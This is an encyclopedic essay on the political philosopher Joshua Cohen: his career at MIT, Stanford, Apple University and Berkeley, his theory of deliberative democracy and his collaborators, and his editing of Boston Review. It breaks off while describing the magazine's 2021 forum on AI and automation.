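# Joshua Cohen: his career, his theory of democracy and his writing on digital technology and AI

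## From Yale and Harvard to MIT, Stanford, Apple and Berkeley

Joshua Cohen (born 1951) is an American political philosopher who works mainly on democracy and on what entitles a government to bind people who disagree with it. He defends deliberative democracy, the view that political power is legitimate when its use stems from public argument among free and equal citizens who give one another reasons. He taught at MIT and then at Stanford, has edited the magazine *Boston Review* since 1991, and has worked since 2011 at Apple University, Apple's internal training programme for employees. He is not the novelist Joshua Cohen or the psychoanalyst Josh Cohen.

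Much of the debate about AI concerns who decides what people read and hear, and whether citizens can still reason together when software selects or writes much of it. Cohen has a developed theory of what such reasoning requires, and in 2024 he gave Oxford's annual lecture on ethics and AI. He also works for Apple, whose devices people use to take part in these discussions. The job could give him knowledge most philosophers lack, but it could also limit what he is free to say. How far it does either depends on what the job is and how he came to it.

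### Yale, Harvard and John Rawls

Cohen went to college meaning to study law, but the Vietnam War turned him towards politics. He did not fear the draft, because his lottery number was high enough to spare him. According to Stanford Law School's *New Faculty*, he was disturbed that the country's leaders had not been open about parts of the American involvement, which he thought at odds with everything democracy was supposed to be. Two courses in political philosophy convinced him to pursue the subject, which let him keep up his interest in both law and democracy. He remembered the teachers as "really smart guys who were interested in everything". He took a BA and an MA in philosophy at Yale, both in 1973, and a doctorate at Harvard in 1979.

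His supervisor at Harvard was John Rawls (1921–2002), whose *A Theory of Justice* (1971) shaped the debates in English-language political philosophy for the next half-century. Rawls pictures a just society as a system of fair cooperation among free and equal persons. Its members differ in religion and in what they want from life, but they share one constitution and one economy, which shape everyone's prospects from birth. Rawls asks what terms people would accept if none of them knew their own class, talents or beliefs, so that nobody could choose terms to favour themselves. He argues that they would choose two principles.

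The first principle gives every person the same full set of basic liberties, among them freedom of speech and conscience and the right to vote. The second sets two conditions on social and economic inequalities. People with similar talent and motivation must have similar chances of reaching the better positions, whatever family they come from (fair equality of opportunity), and economic inequalities must be of greatest benefit to the least advantaged (the difference principle). The basic liberties have priority, so a society may not restrict free speech to raise incomes.

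People often get Rawls's difference principle slightly wrong. The Stanford Daily's *London-based economist calls for turning Rawlsian philosophy into democratic policy* (2024), a report on a book talk that Cohen moderated, describes it first as a rule that inequalities must serve the general good and then as a rule that they must most benefit the worst off. These are different tests. Suppose one economy pays everybody 10, a second pays half the population 40 and the other half 12, and a third pays those halves 100 and 9. The third has by far the largest total, but under Rawls's principle the second is best because the poorer half does best there.

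Cohen took from his teacher, John Rawls, a view of the philosopher's job as much as a set of principles. In *Reflections on Democracy's Fragility*, Cohen argues that Rawls wrote from the beginning as a citizen adding to a public discussion, never as a judge standing outside it. Even Rawls's dissertation, on how people assess moral character, defended reasoned argument about ethics partly because democracy depends on it. Cohen also discusses at length Rawls's account of Germany before 1933. In that account, the parties behaved like pressure groups, each seeking what it could get for its own supporters, and rarely made the appeals to justice or the common good that might have held a majority together. Citizens therefore never came to share an allegiance to principles of justice, which Rawls thought was fatal to German democracy. Mandle and Reidy (2015), in *Cohen, Joshua*, credit Cohen's writing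 in turn with a significant effect on Rawls's mature thought.

### MIT and Stanford

MIT News' *Cohen is named to Sloan Chair* (December 1995) reports that Cohen came to MIT in 1977 as an instructor in philosophy and political science. He became an assistant professor with a joint appointment in 1979, an associate professor in 1984 and a full professor in 1990. He chaired both departments at different times, including political science from 1997.

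That is an unusual position for someone with no degree in the subject. In an interview with Feldman (2002), *The hopeful democrat*, he explained that political science departments elsewhere had been breaking up over intellectual quarrels, and that it helped to have a philosopher who belonged to none of the camps. He thought his own work benefited just as much, because political philosophers tend to neglect what their ideas imply for institutions, and political scientists kept him from getting too abstract. He also liked MIT for being unpretentious and for having more of the temper of "problem solving engineers" than of literary theorists, which makes his later move to Apple a little less surprising.

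Stanford's senior offer to Cohen became public in April 2005, when the philosophy blog Leiter Reports published *Stanford Making Bids for Philosophers Josh Cohen, Skyrms* (2005). He had accepted by November. According to the blog's *Political Philosopher Cohen from MIT to Stanford*, his post was half in political science, a quarter in law and a quarter in philosophy, and he would also direct a new centre for global justice. The blog welcomed the appointment because Stanford had been one of the few leading law schools without a philosopher, but it doubted that one person with so many commitments could anchor the university's planned joint degree in law and philosophy. Cohen wanted to be among lawyers because they ask about principles and institutions together, which he found a good way to test abstract ideas of a just society.

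The centre became the Program on Global Justice, at Stanford's Freeman Spogli Institute for International Studies. Cohen had come to the subject fairly late, and his work there covered human rights, fair distribution between countries and labour standards in supply chains.

At the same institute, Cohen led a second programme, the Program on Liberation Technology, with the political scientist Larry Diamond and the computer scientist Terry Winograd. It studied how people could use mobile phones and the internet to defend their rights and improve their living conditions, mostly in poor or undemocratic countries. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Joshua Cohen* lists him as a principal investigator. He also taught at Stanford's design school, the d.school. The Freeman Spogli Institute's *Joshua Cohen* includes a news item about a d.school class whose students developed information technology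 for health care in Kenya. By the time Apple employed him, he had already spent time around designers and was interested in whom their designs served.

Biographies disagree about when Cohen started at MIT and when he moved to Stanford. Some date his start at MIT to 1977 and others to 1979, and Cohen's own accounts support both. In Harvard Magazine's *Boston Review editor Joshua Cohen on “Fake News” and the Post-Trump Media*, he said he started teaching in 1979, but he had told Feldman that he spent 20 years in the political science department before taking it over in 1997. According to the MIT announcement, he arrived in 1977 and became a professor in 1979, which explains both dates. For the move to Stanford, the profiles at Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI (*Josh Cohen*) and Wisconsin's Havens Wright Center (*Josh Cohen*) give 2005, and other accounts give 2007. Cohen accepted the job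 in 2005, but the best date for the move is 2006. The notice of November 2005 gave his start as "next fall", and Mandle and Reidy's figure of 29 years at MIT, counted from 1977, also gives 2006.

### Apple University

Steve Jobs created Apple University in 2008 and hired Joel Podolny, then dean of Yale's School of Management, to lead it. MacRumors' *Apple's Secretive Internal Training Program Detailed in New Profile* summarises what employees told *The New York Times* about it in 2014. The university runs courses all year on Apple's campus, and staff sign up for those that match their jobs and backgrounds. One course covers past decisions, such as Jobs's reluctant agreement to let the iPod work with Windows. Another helps founders fit in after Apple has bought their companies.

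Cohen joined Apple in 2011 while still a Stanford professor. He went full-time on 15 October 2014 and gave up his post at Stanford, where he is now emeritus. In The Glenn Gould Foundation's *A Conversation between Prof. Joshua Cohen and Robert Harris* (2017), he said that he hadn't planned the move and "really had no idea what it would be like". He said he stayed because he found the work interesting and somewhat connected to what he had done before.

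His best-known course, "The Best Things", takes its name from a remark by Jobs that people who want to make great products should expose themselves to the best things humans have done and bring those into their own work. Cohen told Berkeley Law (2015) that the aim was to get employees thinking about ideas that might matter to their decisions and their dealings with the rest of the world. He looked for great products that people wouldn't ordinarily call products. He started with Central Park in New York, then Glenn Gould's recording of Bach's *Goldberg Variations*, and later added the discovery of the Higgs particle at the Large Hadron Collider.

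Central Park suits the course because it looks natural but is entirely artificial. The site was a rocky swamp before Frederick Law Olmsted and Calvert Vaux designed a landscape for it. MacRumors took the lesson for Apple's staff to be that complicated computer technology should feel natural to use. Cohen is also interested in the park's democratic purpose. In a 2013 interview, excerpted that year in The Dish's *Bringing The Outdoors To The Masses*, he pointed out that only rich New Yorkers of the mid-nineteenth century could travel to the Adirondack mountains, and that the designers meant to give poorer ones the same experience at home. Olmsted rejected the view that beauty was wasted on ordinary people. Cohen likes to quote Vaux's description of the job as translating democratic ideas into trees and dirt. In a 2017 *Boston Review* essay on the park as a public good, Cohen wrote that it had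 to help "shape a sense of a we".

The Gould session is a three-hour seminar for about 15 people at a time, most of them in senior positions, Cohen told Global News (*How Apple and its products are inspired by Canadian great Glenn Gould*). He gave a public version at the University of Toronto's Rotman School of Management on 18 October 2016. According to Roger (2016), in *What Glenn Gould Taught Steve Jobs About Human Creativity*, Cohen first taught the audience some Bach, then compared Gould's recordings of 1955 and 1981, asking listeners to find the difference in the beat between two performances of Variation 18. Cohen argued that Gould's standards had an ethical side. Gould wanted to give listeners an experience of ecstasy that would distance them from the everyday world, and he recorded many takes in the studio and spliced the best together because he thought this served that purpose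 better than a concert could. Cohen applied this to technology companies in an interview with Maclean's that week, saying "It's not innovation for innovation's sake" and that a product has to have some important human good at stake in it.

Roger admired the lecture but thought it left something out. Gould dismissed live performance altogether and imagined a world of people listening alone, cut off from one another. Cohen came closest to replying a year later, in a conversation with the broadcaster Robert Harris. In a concert hall, he said, people look around to see how they are supposed to respond, whereas a recording reaches them one at a time and leaves the response to them. He connected this with John Stuart Mill's worry about the tyranny of the crowd. That is a fair point about conformity, but Roger's complaint was about what people lose when they stop listening together. Cohen's other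 example, Central Park, supports that complaint, because he admired the park for bringing strangers into the same place. Headphones can be as open to everyone as a park is and still have the opposite effect on a democratic public.

### The dispute over interviews

*Apple Employs An In-House Philosopher* (Quartz, April 2019) reported that Apple would not let Cohen discuss his work there. Cohen was willing to describe it and asked the company's press department for permission in October 2018 and April 2019. Apple refused both times, and also refused a request from Quartz. Rob Reich, a political scientist at Stanford, told Quartz that a professor at an ordinary university would not have to ask. Quartz used the Central Park essay to criticize Apple, arguing that knowledge is a public good like a park, so a company that stops a philosopher from talking to the press restricts access to that good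 and narrows democratic discussion.

The objection has some force, particularly against a man who decided early, as he told Harvard Magazine, to keep one foot in the academy and the other in public life. But the refusals fit a general habit of secrecy at Apple, which had also declined to make instructors available to The New York Times in 2014, according to Electronic Design. And Cohen had talked to Maclean's and Global News about his Apple seminars, including the class size. Both were writing friendly pieces about Gould, and Apple may mind that sort of interview less than an open-ended one about Cohen's work there.

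Cohen has continued to speak and publish outside the company. Five months after the Quartz article, he was due to give the Gould lecture in Toronto again, at a public event advertised in Ludwig Van's *Gould’s Variations & the Human Qualities that Foster Remarkable Creativity*. Stanford University's *Joshua Cohen* lists a 2022 paper in *Management Science* on worker turnover and productivity in manufacturing. His essay on democracy's fragility cites work from 2021, so it also dates from his Apple years. In it, he assumes a society in which all the politically active citizens are reasonable, meaning that each accepts basic liberties, some form of democracy and decent resources for everyone. He argues that even these people may disagree so deeply about justice, and have such conflicting interests, that distrust and resentment build up and weaken their commitment to democracy. He warns his likely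 readers against blaming every problem on other people's unreasonableness. At the Stanford book talk in October 2024, he took up a related theme, telling the audience that a defensive "liberalism of fear" may be a poor way to defend the ideal of fair cooperation.

Quartz's complaint is therefore only partly right. Apple has kept the public from learning much about what Cohen does for the company, or whether his teaching has ever changed a product, but there is no sign that it has stopped him from doing philosophy in public. The secrecy still matters to readers of his work on digital technology, because his time at Apple is the part of his experience that would be most useful to hear about.

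### Berkeley and his present posts

Cohen had meanwhile gone back to a university part-time. In January 2015, Leiter Reports' *Joshua Cohen, formerly Stanford, now at Apple, will take up part-time post* announced that from 1 July he would spend one day a week at the University of California, Berkeley, as Distinguished Senior Fellow in Law, Philosophy and Political Science. His main duty was a workshop at which outside speakers present unfinished work in legal, moral and political philosophy. The workshop was to alternate between the law school's Kadish Center and the Social Sciences Matrix, a research centre in the College of Letters and Science. He would also sit on dissertation committees. He told Berkeley Law that he wanted students to encounter ideas from a wide range of fields, which is similar to what he had valued about his two appointments at MIT.

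His exact title at Apple is less certain. An undated profile at Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI, where he lectured in 2024, describes him as Acting Dean of Apple University. The Stanford Daily called him an Apple University professor in October 2024. The Havens Wright Center profile mentions the Oxford lecture, so it dates from 2024 or later. It places him "on the faculty" at Apple, does not mention a deanship, and still lists the Berkeley fellowship. He probably still held both the Apple and Berkeley posts in 2024 or shortly afterwards, and the deanship was probably temporary, as the word "acting" implies.

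## Democracy as public reasoning: the main works and collaborators

Cohen's reputation as a philosopher rests above all on a short paper he wrote at MIT, *Deliberation and Democratic Legitimacy* (1989). The political scientist Joseph Bessette had already used the term "deliberative democracy" in 1980, but Cohen defined it precisely enough for people to argue about it. Editors reprinted the paper in anthologies in 1997, 2002 and 2006.

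Cohen began by disagreeing with Rawls about the basis for a view they shared. Both thought that politics in a just society should be an argument about the common good among citizens with equal influence, rather than a contest between interest groups. Rawls derived this from his idea of fairness. Cohen doubted that it followed, because groups could also bargain on fair terms. He concluded that public argument had to be an ideal in its own right.

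### The ideal deliberative procedure

Cohen describes an imaginary procedure for collective decisions and proposes that real institutions copy it as far as they can. The participants are free, in that no earlier authority or rule binds them except the conditions that make the discussion possible, and they treat the result as sufficient reason to comply. They give reasons for their proposals, and only those reasons settle which proposals succeed. They are formally equal, since anyone may raise an issue, make or criticise a proposal, or vote, and substantively equal, since wealth and power do not affect anyone's chance to contribute. They aim for a consensus that everyone has reason to accept, and decide by majority vote if they cannot reach one. Outcomes are legitimate, Cohen writes, if and only if they "could be the object of a free and reasoned agreement among equals".

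The main rival is the aggregative view, on which a decision treats people as equals when it gives equal weight to everyone's interests, usually through majority rule. Suppose a town of 1,000 households has $300,000 left over at the end of the year. It can give each household $300 back or rebuild a storm drain whose failures flood the 400 homes nearest the river. The 600 households on the hill prefer the money, so the rebate wins.

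On the deliberative view, the hill households have not yet given a reason. Cohen writes that my preferences may be enough for me to propose something, but I can't expect other people to treat them as a reason to agree. The hill households might argue that the riverside owners bought cheaply because they knew about the floods. The owners might answer that the floods got worse after the town allowed new building on the hill, which sends more rainwater down. If that is true, the argument for the rebate is much weaker, and the town might build the drain and charge the owners part of the cost.

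Adding up gains and losses could also favour the drain. If the next flood would cost each riverside home $2,000, the drain would save $800,000, far more than the rebate is worth. But a town that decided only by this sum would build the drain no matter who had caused the flooding, whereas a deliberating town would want to know who had caused it.

Some critics think Cohen says too little about voting. The political scientist Adam Przeworski complained that theorists of deliberation ignore the "vulgar fact" that it ends in voting. Cohen admits that even ideal discussion may not produce agreement. He answers that people who have had to look for reasons others could accept will vote on a different question, and that the search will gradually change what they want. The second claim is psychological, and the paper offers no evidence for it, so the hill households could learn to talk about the common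 good and still vote for the $300.

### Objections and replies

Cohen answers four other objections in the paper. One is that the ideal is sectarian, because it favours people who think the best life is one of active citizenship. He replies that deliberative democracy is a view about how to justify power, so people can accept it without sharing that view of the best life.

The political scientist William Riker raised another objection, that majorities have no coherent will to express. Suppose the town adds a library to its options, and its voters split into three equal groups. The first ranks the options drain, library, rebate; the second, library, rebate, drain; and the third, rebate, drain, library. Two-thirds prefer the drain to the library, two-thirds the library to the rebate, and two-thirds the rebate to the drain. Whoever sets the order of votes can therefore decide the result. Cohen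 replies that he never assumed that institutions merely record a popular will that already exists. Citizens can deliberate about the voting rules too, and a result that depends on rules they have chosen for good reasons is not arbitrary. He later added that public reasoning can reduce the differences between people's preferences, which would make such cycles rarer. Both replies are reasonable, but the first helps only where people find it easier to agree about voting rules than about policies.

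A more serious worry is that basic liberties would depend on what the majority decides after discussion. Cohen answers that a majority which silenced people would destroy the conditions that give its decisions authority. This answer works well for political speech but less well for private worship, which contributes little to public debate. In *Democracy and Liberty* (1998) he gave a better answer for religion. Reasonable people hold incompatible views of life, and believers regard their religious duties as overriding, so a majority cannot give believers a reason for suppressing their faith that they could be expected to accept.

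The last of the four objections is that Cohen's theory is irrelevant to countries with millions of citizens, who cannot all meet in one place. Cohen wanted political parties to provide the places for argument instead, because parties deal with the whole range of issues. He wanted the parties to be publicly funded because the rich would otherwise dominate them.

Later critics took the point about wealth much further, arguing that powerful people have no need to listen to reasons. Farrell (2009), in *Josh Cohen on Deliberation and Power*, quotes Cohen's reply that deliberative democracy is an ideal for collective decisions and "not a universal political strategy". A rough balance of power may have to come first. A union may need to strike before the employer will discuss anything, and a believer in deliberation can support the strike. The reply preserves the ideal, but it also means that the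 ideal gives the least guidance where people most lack power.

Pottle argues in *Democratic Equality Beyond Deliberation* that balancing power may still not be enough. If the concepts people use in debate mostly reflect the experience of advantaged groups, other citizens may be unable to make themselves understood even when everyone weighs their reasons fairly. Cohen's conditions give people equal chances to contribute but don't address the vocabulary available to them. A defender could point to the term "sexual harassment", which American women coined in the 1970s after comparing experiences that each had thought private. The term then entered the law through public argument. But the women first needed somewhere to talk among themselves, so how people organise matters in a deliberative democracy as well as how they debate.

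### Joel Rogers and associative democracy

Before the 1989 paper, Cohen was already working on organisation with Joel Rogers, who teaches law, politics and sociology at the University of Wisconsin–Madison. Their first book, *On Democracy* (1983), is about why political equality means so little in a capitalist country. Owners of capital decide whether to invest, and everyone else's jobs and wages depend on that decision. Governments and workers therefore have good reason to keep profits up, even without bribery or lobbying. Workers who tried to replace capitalism would first lose income for years, so it is rational for them to settle for a raise. Cohen and Rogers concluded that a real democracy would need public control of investment and democracy in the workplace.

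By the 1990s few people on the left still expected the state to run the economy. In *Power and Reason*, Cohen and Rogers separate socialism's egalitarian values from its strategy for achieving them, and say the democratic left had spent more than two decades looking for a "post-socialist" project. In *Associations and Democracy* (1995), they proposed their own, associative democracy, which would use public policy to shape groups such as unions so that they serve equality and democratic government.

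Groups of this kind know things that officials don't. A safety inspector might visit a factory once every several years, while the workers are there every day and can see which machines are missing guards. Groups can also speak for people with little money and persuade their own members to keep to an agreement. A government could therefore help workers to organise, give their safety committees legal powers and let them enforce standards that inspectors cannot.

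Groups with public powers might use them for their own benefit. James Madison called this the problem of faction, and many economists blamed it for slow growth in the 1970s. Cohen and Rogers accept the danger but deny that selfishness is a fixed feature of groups. Laws on taxes, bargaining and membership already affect which groups exist and how they behave, so better laws could make groups less selfish.

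Size is one example, following reasoning that the economist Mancur Olson published in 1982. Suppose a union can win its members $10 million at a cost of $30 million, spread evenly across all workers. If the union represents 2 per cent of workers, its members bear only $600,000 of the cost and the deal is worth making. If it represents 60 per cent, they bear $18 million and it isn't. A government can therefore encourage broad groups over narrow ones. It can also require leaders to answer to their members, and make public powers expire unless the legislature renews them.

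These safeguards are sensible, but they assume a government strong enough to discipline the groups it has empowered. If the government were that independent of organised interests, faction would already be a smaller problem. Many campaigning organisations also have donors and staff but no members who could vote the leaders out, so it is hard to say whom they represent. The scheme fits unions best, and American unions were shrinking when Cohen and Rogers wrote.

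### Charles Sabel and directly-deliberative polyarchy

Charles Sabel, now a professor at Columbia Law School, had studied manufacturers that kept changing their products and relied on skilled workers to solve problems as they arose. In *Directly‐Deliberative Polyarchy* (1997), he and Cohen asked whether citizens could run public services in a similar way. "Polyarchy" is the political scientist Robert Dahl's word for a system with free elections, votes for nearly all adults, and freedom to speak, organise and find information. Cohen and Sabel keep these features and add local bodies in which the people who use or provide a service decide about it directly, by discussion. Each body must compare its results with those of other bodies.

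Their examples include community policing, schools run partly by parents and teachers, and regional training schemes. Community policing shows how the process works:

1. Residents and the officers on their beat meet and choose a problem, such as burglaries from one alley.
2. They agree on a plan and a target, perhaps better lighting and a third fewer burglaries in a year.
3. They carry out the plan and publish the results.
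4. They look at what similar neighbourhoods have done. If another one halved its burglaries with a different plan, they have to explain why they should not copy it.
5. The city revises its general standards in the light of all the results, and the local groups start again.

The comparison distinguishes this from ordinary decentralisation. Residents of a neighbourhood left to itself may never find out that its policing is bad, and a central office may impose one plan on places that differ. Cohen and Sabel thought that many problems had become too varied and changeable for central rules, and that neither markets nor stronger community ties would solve them. They noticed that some of the new bodies had appeared where community organisations were weak.

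They also raise four objections, including the burden of "endless evening meetings". Another is that most people cannot take part in most decisions, which they answer by dividing decisions among many bodies. A third is that discussion seems to need more agreement than large and diverse societies have. They respond by giving each body a practical problem on which people of different beliefs can work. The last is that local majorities may mistreat local minorities. To prevent this, they rely on elected legislatures, which authorise and fund the bodies, and on courts, which can require a body to show that it considered other people's rights and experience.

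A local body thus answers to its own participants, to similar bodies elsewhere, and to legislatures and courts. This may not be enough. Comparing police beats puts pressure on a bad one only if the figures are accurate and somebody has the power to act on them. The legal theorist William Scheuerman objects in *Democratic Experimentalism or Capitalist Synchronization?* that the model gives too little weight to the traditional virtues of the rule of law, and may merely fit the law to the needs of flexible capitalism. Standards that local groups keep revising are hard for an outsider to know in advance, and a large company can follow the changes more easily than a tenant can. Cohen and Sabel can fairly answer that fixed rules also fail people when conditions change, though this is a better reason to revise a training programme than to revise someone's protection from the police.

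The paper came out in the *European Law Journal*. The European Union was an obvious place to apply its model, because the EU makes binding rules without a single people or a strong parliament behind them. Gerstenberg (1997), in *Law's Polyarchy*, immediately connected the model to the debate about the EU.

Cohen and Sabel later took up justice between countries. The philosopher Thomas Nagel had argued in 2005 that demands for equality arise only inside a state, because only a state coerces people while claiming to act in their name. He thought we owe people outside our state humanitarian help and little more. In *Extra Rempublicam Nulla Justitia?* (2006), Cohen and Sabel reply that Nagel overlooks obligations that are stronger than humanitarian help but weaker than equality. They argue that the World Trade Organization makes rules a poor country cannot realistically refuse, so it owes the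 people of that country some say and some concern for their interests, even if it doesn't owe them an equal share of the world's income. This seems right, and it doesn't depend on Cohen and Sabel's hopes for local problem-solving. They leave fairly open how much say and concern people are owed.

### Archon Fung and the limits of participation

Archon Fung, who took his doctorate at MIT and is a professor at Harvard's Kennedy School, studied these local bodies in practice, including Chicago's community policing and school councils. He has since become Cohen's main collaborator on the digital public sphere. In *Radical Democracy* (2004), he and Cohen concluded that wider participation and better deliberation, which critics of ordinary representative government usually ask for together, can conflict.

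Small groups deliberate better than large ones, partly because each person has more time to speak. In a two-hour meeting, 20 people can speak for six minutes each, while 2,000 people would get less than four seconds each. However, the people who turn up may be unlike those who don't. Questions that require expertise make this worse, because few people are well prepared to discuss them.

Cohen and Fung consider two ways of having both. One relies on the informal public sphere, the open and unorganised discussion that shapes opinion but takes no binding decisions. Almost anyone can join it, but nothing guarantees that a government will listen. The other relies on local bodies like those Sabel and Cohen described, which make decisions but involve few people on few subjects. Cohen and Fung hope to connect the two, though they do not fully work out how. People who had worked on a school council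 would bring what they learned into the wider discussion, and that discussion would keep the council from serving only those who attend. This gives the informal public sphere a much larger role than it had in the 1989 paper, where Cohen looked to political parties.

### The books

*Philosophy, Politics, Democracy* (2009) collects Cohen's essays on democracy, including the 1989 paper. *The Arc of the Moral Universe* (2010) ranges more widely. In its title essay, Cohen argues that slavery ended partly because it was unjust. Slavery denied people material well-being, autonomy and dignity, and slaves resisted it for that reason, which made the system costly to maintain. Its injustice also convinced abolitionists, who might not have fought so hard against a merely inefficient system. A sceptic can say that the suffering and people's beliefs about it are enough to explain these effects, without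 the injustice itself. Cohen replies that calling slavery unjust identifies what was wrong with it in a way that explains both the resistance and the beliefs. He doesn't claim that injustice was the only cause or that unjust systems always fall.

In *Rousseau: A Free Community of Equals* (2010), Cohen examines Rousseau's puzzle of how people can live under a common authority and still obey only themselves. Rousseau's solution is that citizens give priority to the common good when making laws, and so follow rules they themselves have reason to support. Cohen's 1989 paper plainly draws on this idea of the common good, but in it citizens find the common good by arguing with one another. Rousseau distrusted long debates and took them as a sign that private interests were winning.

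### Good jobs

Cohen returned to the subject of the workplace in *Good Jobs* (2020), a paper for the MIT Task Force on the Work of the Future. He rejects predictions that AI will leave most people without work, partly because companies, researchers and governments choose how to develop the technology and could build tools that amplify what people can do. He also thinks a world without work would be a loss, even with a generous basic income, because work is one of the main ways people learn, use their judgement and contribute to society.

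Cohen had seen work that does none of this. In research on consumer-electronics factories, he studied a plant where workers stayed about 70 days on average. Engineers had divided assembly into steps of 25 to 30 seconds, such as putting in a screw, and had deliberately removed any need for judgement or conversation. Cohen's group asked some workers who had lasted more than a year whether they were proud of it. One said he had no reason to be: "It took me 15 minutes to learn my job." The passage is more pointed because Cohen's own employer depends on factories of this general kind, though he doesn't name the companies.

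Cohen describes a good job as one with features that most people have reason to want. He begins with decent pay, stable hours, safety and a chance to advance, which he calls the standard goods. He argues that employers provide too few such jobs because they bear the cost while workers and the wider democracy get much of the benefit, so public policy has to help. In MIT News' *3 Questions*, he called the standard goods incredibly important but "not ambitious enough". He thinks workers should also have a collective voice in the firm, a purpose they believe in and, in a phrase he takes from the designer William Morris, "pleasure in the work itself".

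Cohen bases his account of pleasure in work on a principle from Rawls, that people enjoy using their abilities and enjoy it more as the activity becomes more complex. Jobs should therefore offer variety, judgement, room to imagine improvements, and collaboration. Repairing a device, for instance, involves diagnosis, unlike assembling it on a line. This standard goes beyond equal opportunity as people usually understand it, because a society could give children of every class the same chance at well-paid jobs even if nearly all of those jobs were dull.

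Cohen's case for worker voice is milder than *On Democracy* might lead one to expect. He argues that a boss who need not consider workers' interests insults them, even if he is kind. But voice, as Cohen defines it, only requires those in charge to take workers' interests into account. He describes the stronger argument, that a firm is a private government and needs the consent of the people it governs, but declines to accept or reject it.

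Cohen ends with a doubt about his own proposal. Work also has to supply other people with things they need, and the most satisfying way to make something may not be the best or the cheapest. Many workers would also choose higher pay over more interesting work. When Henry Ford more than doubled pay in 1914, annual turnover fell from 370 per cent to 16 per cent within about a year, though the work was as dull as before. Cohen's tentative answer is to imagine teams that solve problems with the help of AI and robots, and whose interest in the work makes them productive enough to earn good wages. Unlike Ford's results, this is only a possibility, and it depends on companies choosing to build AI that amplifies workers, which Cohen says in a note he assumes rather than argues for.

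## Editing Boston Review since 1991

Cohen has edited *Boston Review* for longer than he taught at any university. The magazine began in June 1975 as *New Boston Review*, a quarterly of literature and the arts that sold for 75 cents. Under Cohen it became mainly a magazine of political argument. The way it presents arguments closely resembles the public reasoning he was describing in his academic work.

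### How Cohen became editor

Cohen told Harvard Magazine in December 2016 that his wish to combine academic and public work owed a lot to Noam Chomsky, the linguist and critic of American foreign policy, who also taught at MIT. In the 1980s Cohen worked on public projects about nuclear weapons and US policy in Latin America. When *Boston Review* needed an editor in 1991, he saw a chance to do more of this work, and pictured "a left-center-of-gravity magazine of ideas".

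According to Boston Review's *About*, an editorial board replaced the previous editor, Margaret Ann Roth, in 1991. Its members included Cohen, his later co-author Charles Sabel, the philosopher Anthony Appiah and the union organiser Kris Rondeau. Cohen became editor-in-chief in 1993, and Deborah Chasman joined him as co-editor in 2002. The masthead now lists both as coeditors-in-chief and Chasman also as publisher. When Cohen moved to California, Chasman and the core staff stayed in Cambridge, Massachusetts, so he shouldn't get sole credit for the magazine's work since then.

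Chomsky influenced Boston Review as well as Cohen. In the note that opens the magazine's *Spring 2025 issue* (2025), the editors trace their turn to politics in 1991 to his 1967 essay "The Responsibility of Intellectuals", which argued that intellectuals are privileged and therefore have a duty "to speak the truth and expose lies". They add that ideas grow stronger through dialogue. That is a rather different reason for running a magazine, because a writer who enters a dialogue may turn out to be wrong, while a writer who exposes a lie already knows the truth and wants to spread it.

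### The forum

The magazine's main feature, the forum, follows the second idea. One writer defends a position in a long essay, several others respond, and the first writer replies. The magazine's two forums on AI had ten and eight responses.

The format copies part of the procedure that Cohen set out in 1989 for deliberative democracy. The lead writer makes a proposal and gives reasons for it, other people test the reasons, and the writer has to answer them in public. Readers of an ordinary essay may never come across the best objection to it, but the forum prints that objection in the same issue, so readers can see whether the author has an answer.

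A forum lacks other parts of Cohen's ideal procedure. The ideal lets anyone raise an issue or make a proposal, but in a forum the editors choose the question and the speakers, and the lead writer speaks both first and last. Nobody has to reach a decision either. A forum therefore contributes to the informal public sphere, and it can improve public discussion only if people outside the magazine take up its arguments.

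### Open debate and left-wing convictions

Cohen told Harvard Magazine that *Boston Review* has two identities, as a forum for serious debate between different points of view and as a magazine with its own convictions. He described it as egalitarian about economics and culturally libertarian, by which he meant a belief in wide-open debate and an anti-traditionalist view of matters such as gender. He said that combining the two identities was a challenge.

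The interview took place a month after Donald Trump was first elected president. Cohen had called the election a disaster in a video for readers. He thought Trump's election threatened both open debate and equality, so the magazine could oppose him on both grounds. A harder case would be a well-argued essay for abolishing the minimum wage, which would contribute to open debate but conflict with the magazine's commitment to equality. Cohen didn't say whether he would print such an essay.

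The editors' account of the spring 2025 forum suggests one way they handle the problem. The political scientist Lisa L. Miller argued that the American constitution has too many checks and balances, which powerful people exploit to block reform. The respondents disagreed about how to build a movement for change and make political institutions more responsive, but all of them accepted that the country faced a serious crisis. A debate like this can go into detail about strategy because the participants share so much, but it gives a conservative reader less reason to feel that anyone has answered the conservative case.

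Cohen doesn't think every institution that hosts debate should take sides. In the same interview, he said universities should not take official positions on a president's appointments or platform unless a decision clearly offended a core principle of democracy or the rule of law.

He was also impatient with the idea that better facts would end political disagreement. The magazine had just sent out an appeal with the subject line "An Antidote to Fake News", but Cohen said he never used the term "fake news", because people applied it to both deliberate deception and honest mistakes. He thought scepticism about facts was dangerous, but he also thought it was lazy to say "If you only had the facts right, you would agree with me", and pointed out that no physicist thinks getting the facts right is enough. If he is right, fact-checking can't replace a forum, because people who agree on the facts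 still have to argue about what follows from them.

### Readers and money

The interviewer pointed out to him that people who read *Boston Review* were not the ones believing fake news. Cohen replied that a long, difficult essay is like a stone thrown into a pond. Few people read it, but the ripples can travel far. Thomas Piketty's *Capital in the Twenty-First Century* and Rawls's *A Theory of Justice* had both influenced far more people than had read them. Journalists such as David Leonhardt of *The New York Times* read demanding work on economics and explain it to a much larger audience.

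This is a fair defence of publishing such essays, but Cohen's examples are all successes, and most long essays have no detectable effect. He admitted that he didn't know exactly how ideas spread.

The magazine's direct readership is larger than its print run suggests. Cohen reported in February 2009 that it had been online since 1995, printed 10,000 copies every two months and drew more than 200,000 unique online visitors in the same period. That is at least 20 visitors for every printed copy, although a visitor may have looked at only one page. In Boston Review's *2025 Annual Report*, the editors put the audience at "millions of readers each year". Even if every two-month period had brought entirely new visitors, the 2009 rate would give only about 1.2 million a year, so the audience has probably grown, unless the editors now count readers differently.

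All of this is free to read and carries no advertising, so the magazine depends on gifts. In 2024 it took in about $684,000, including only $30,000 from sales and $269,000 (39 per cent) from board contributions, and spent about $828,000. In 1989 Cohen wanted public funding for political parties because the rich would otherwise dominate them, and a magazine that relies on large donations faces a similar risk. Its contents don't suggest that it flatters the wealthy, but it would struggle to survive if its main donors stopped giving.

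### "Redesigning AI" (2021)

The magazine's first forum on AI came out as a book in May 2021. The lead writer was Daron Acemoglu, an MIT economist who won the Nobel prize in economics in 2024. MIT Sloan's *The AI road not taken* quotes his central complaint, that AI's current path "automates work to an excessive degree" and neglects investment in human productivity. A company might use AI to replace the staff of a call centre, for instance, or to help them solve harder problems. Acemoglu thinks companies replace too many workers without creating new opportunities for them. He also sees AI as a threat to democracy.

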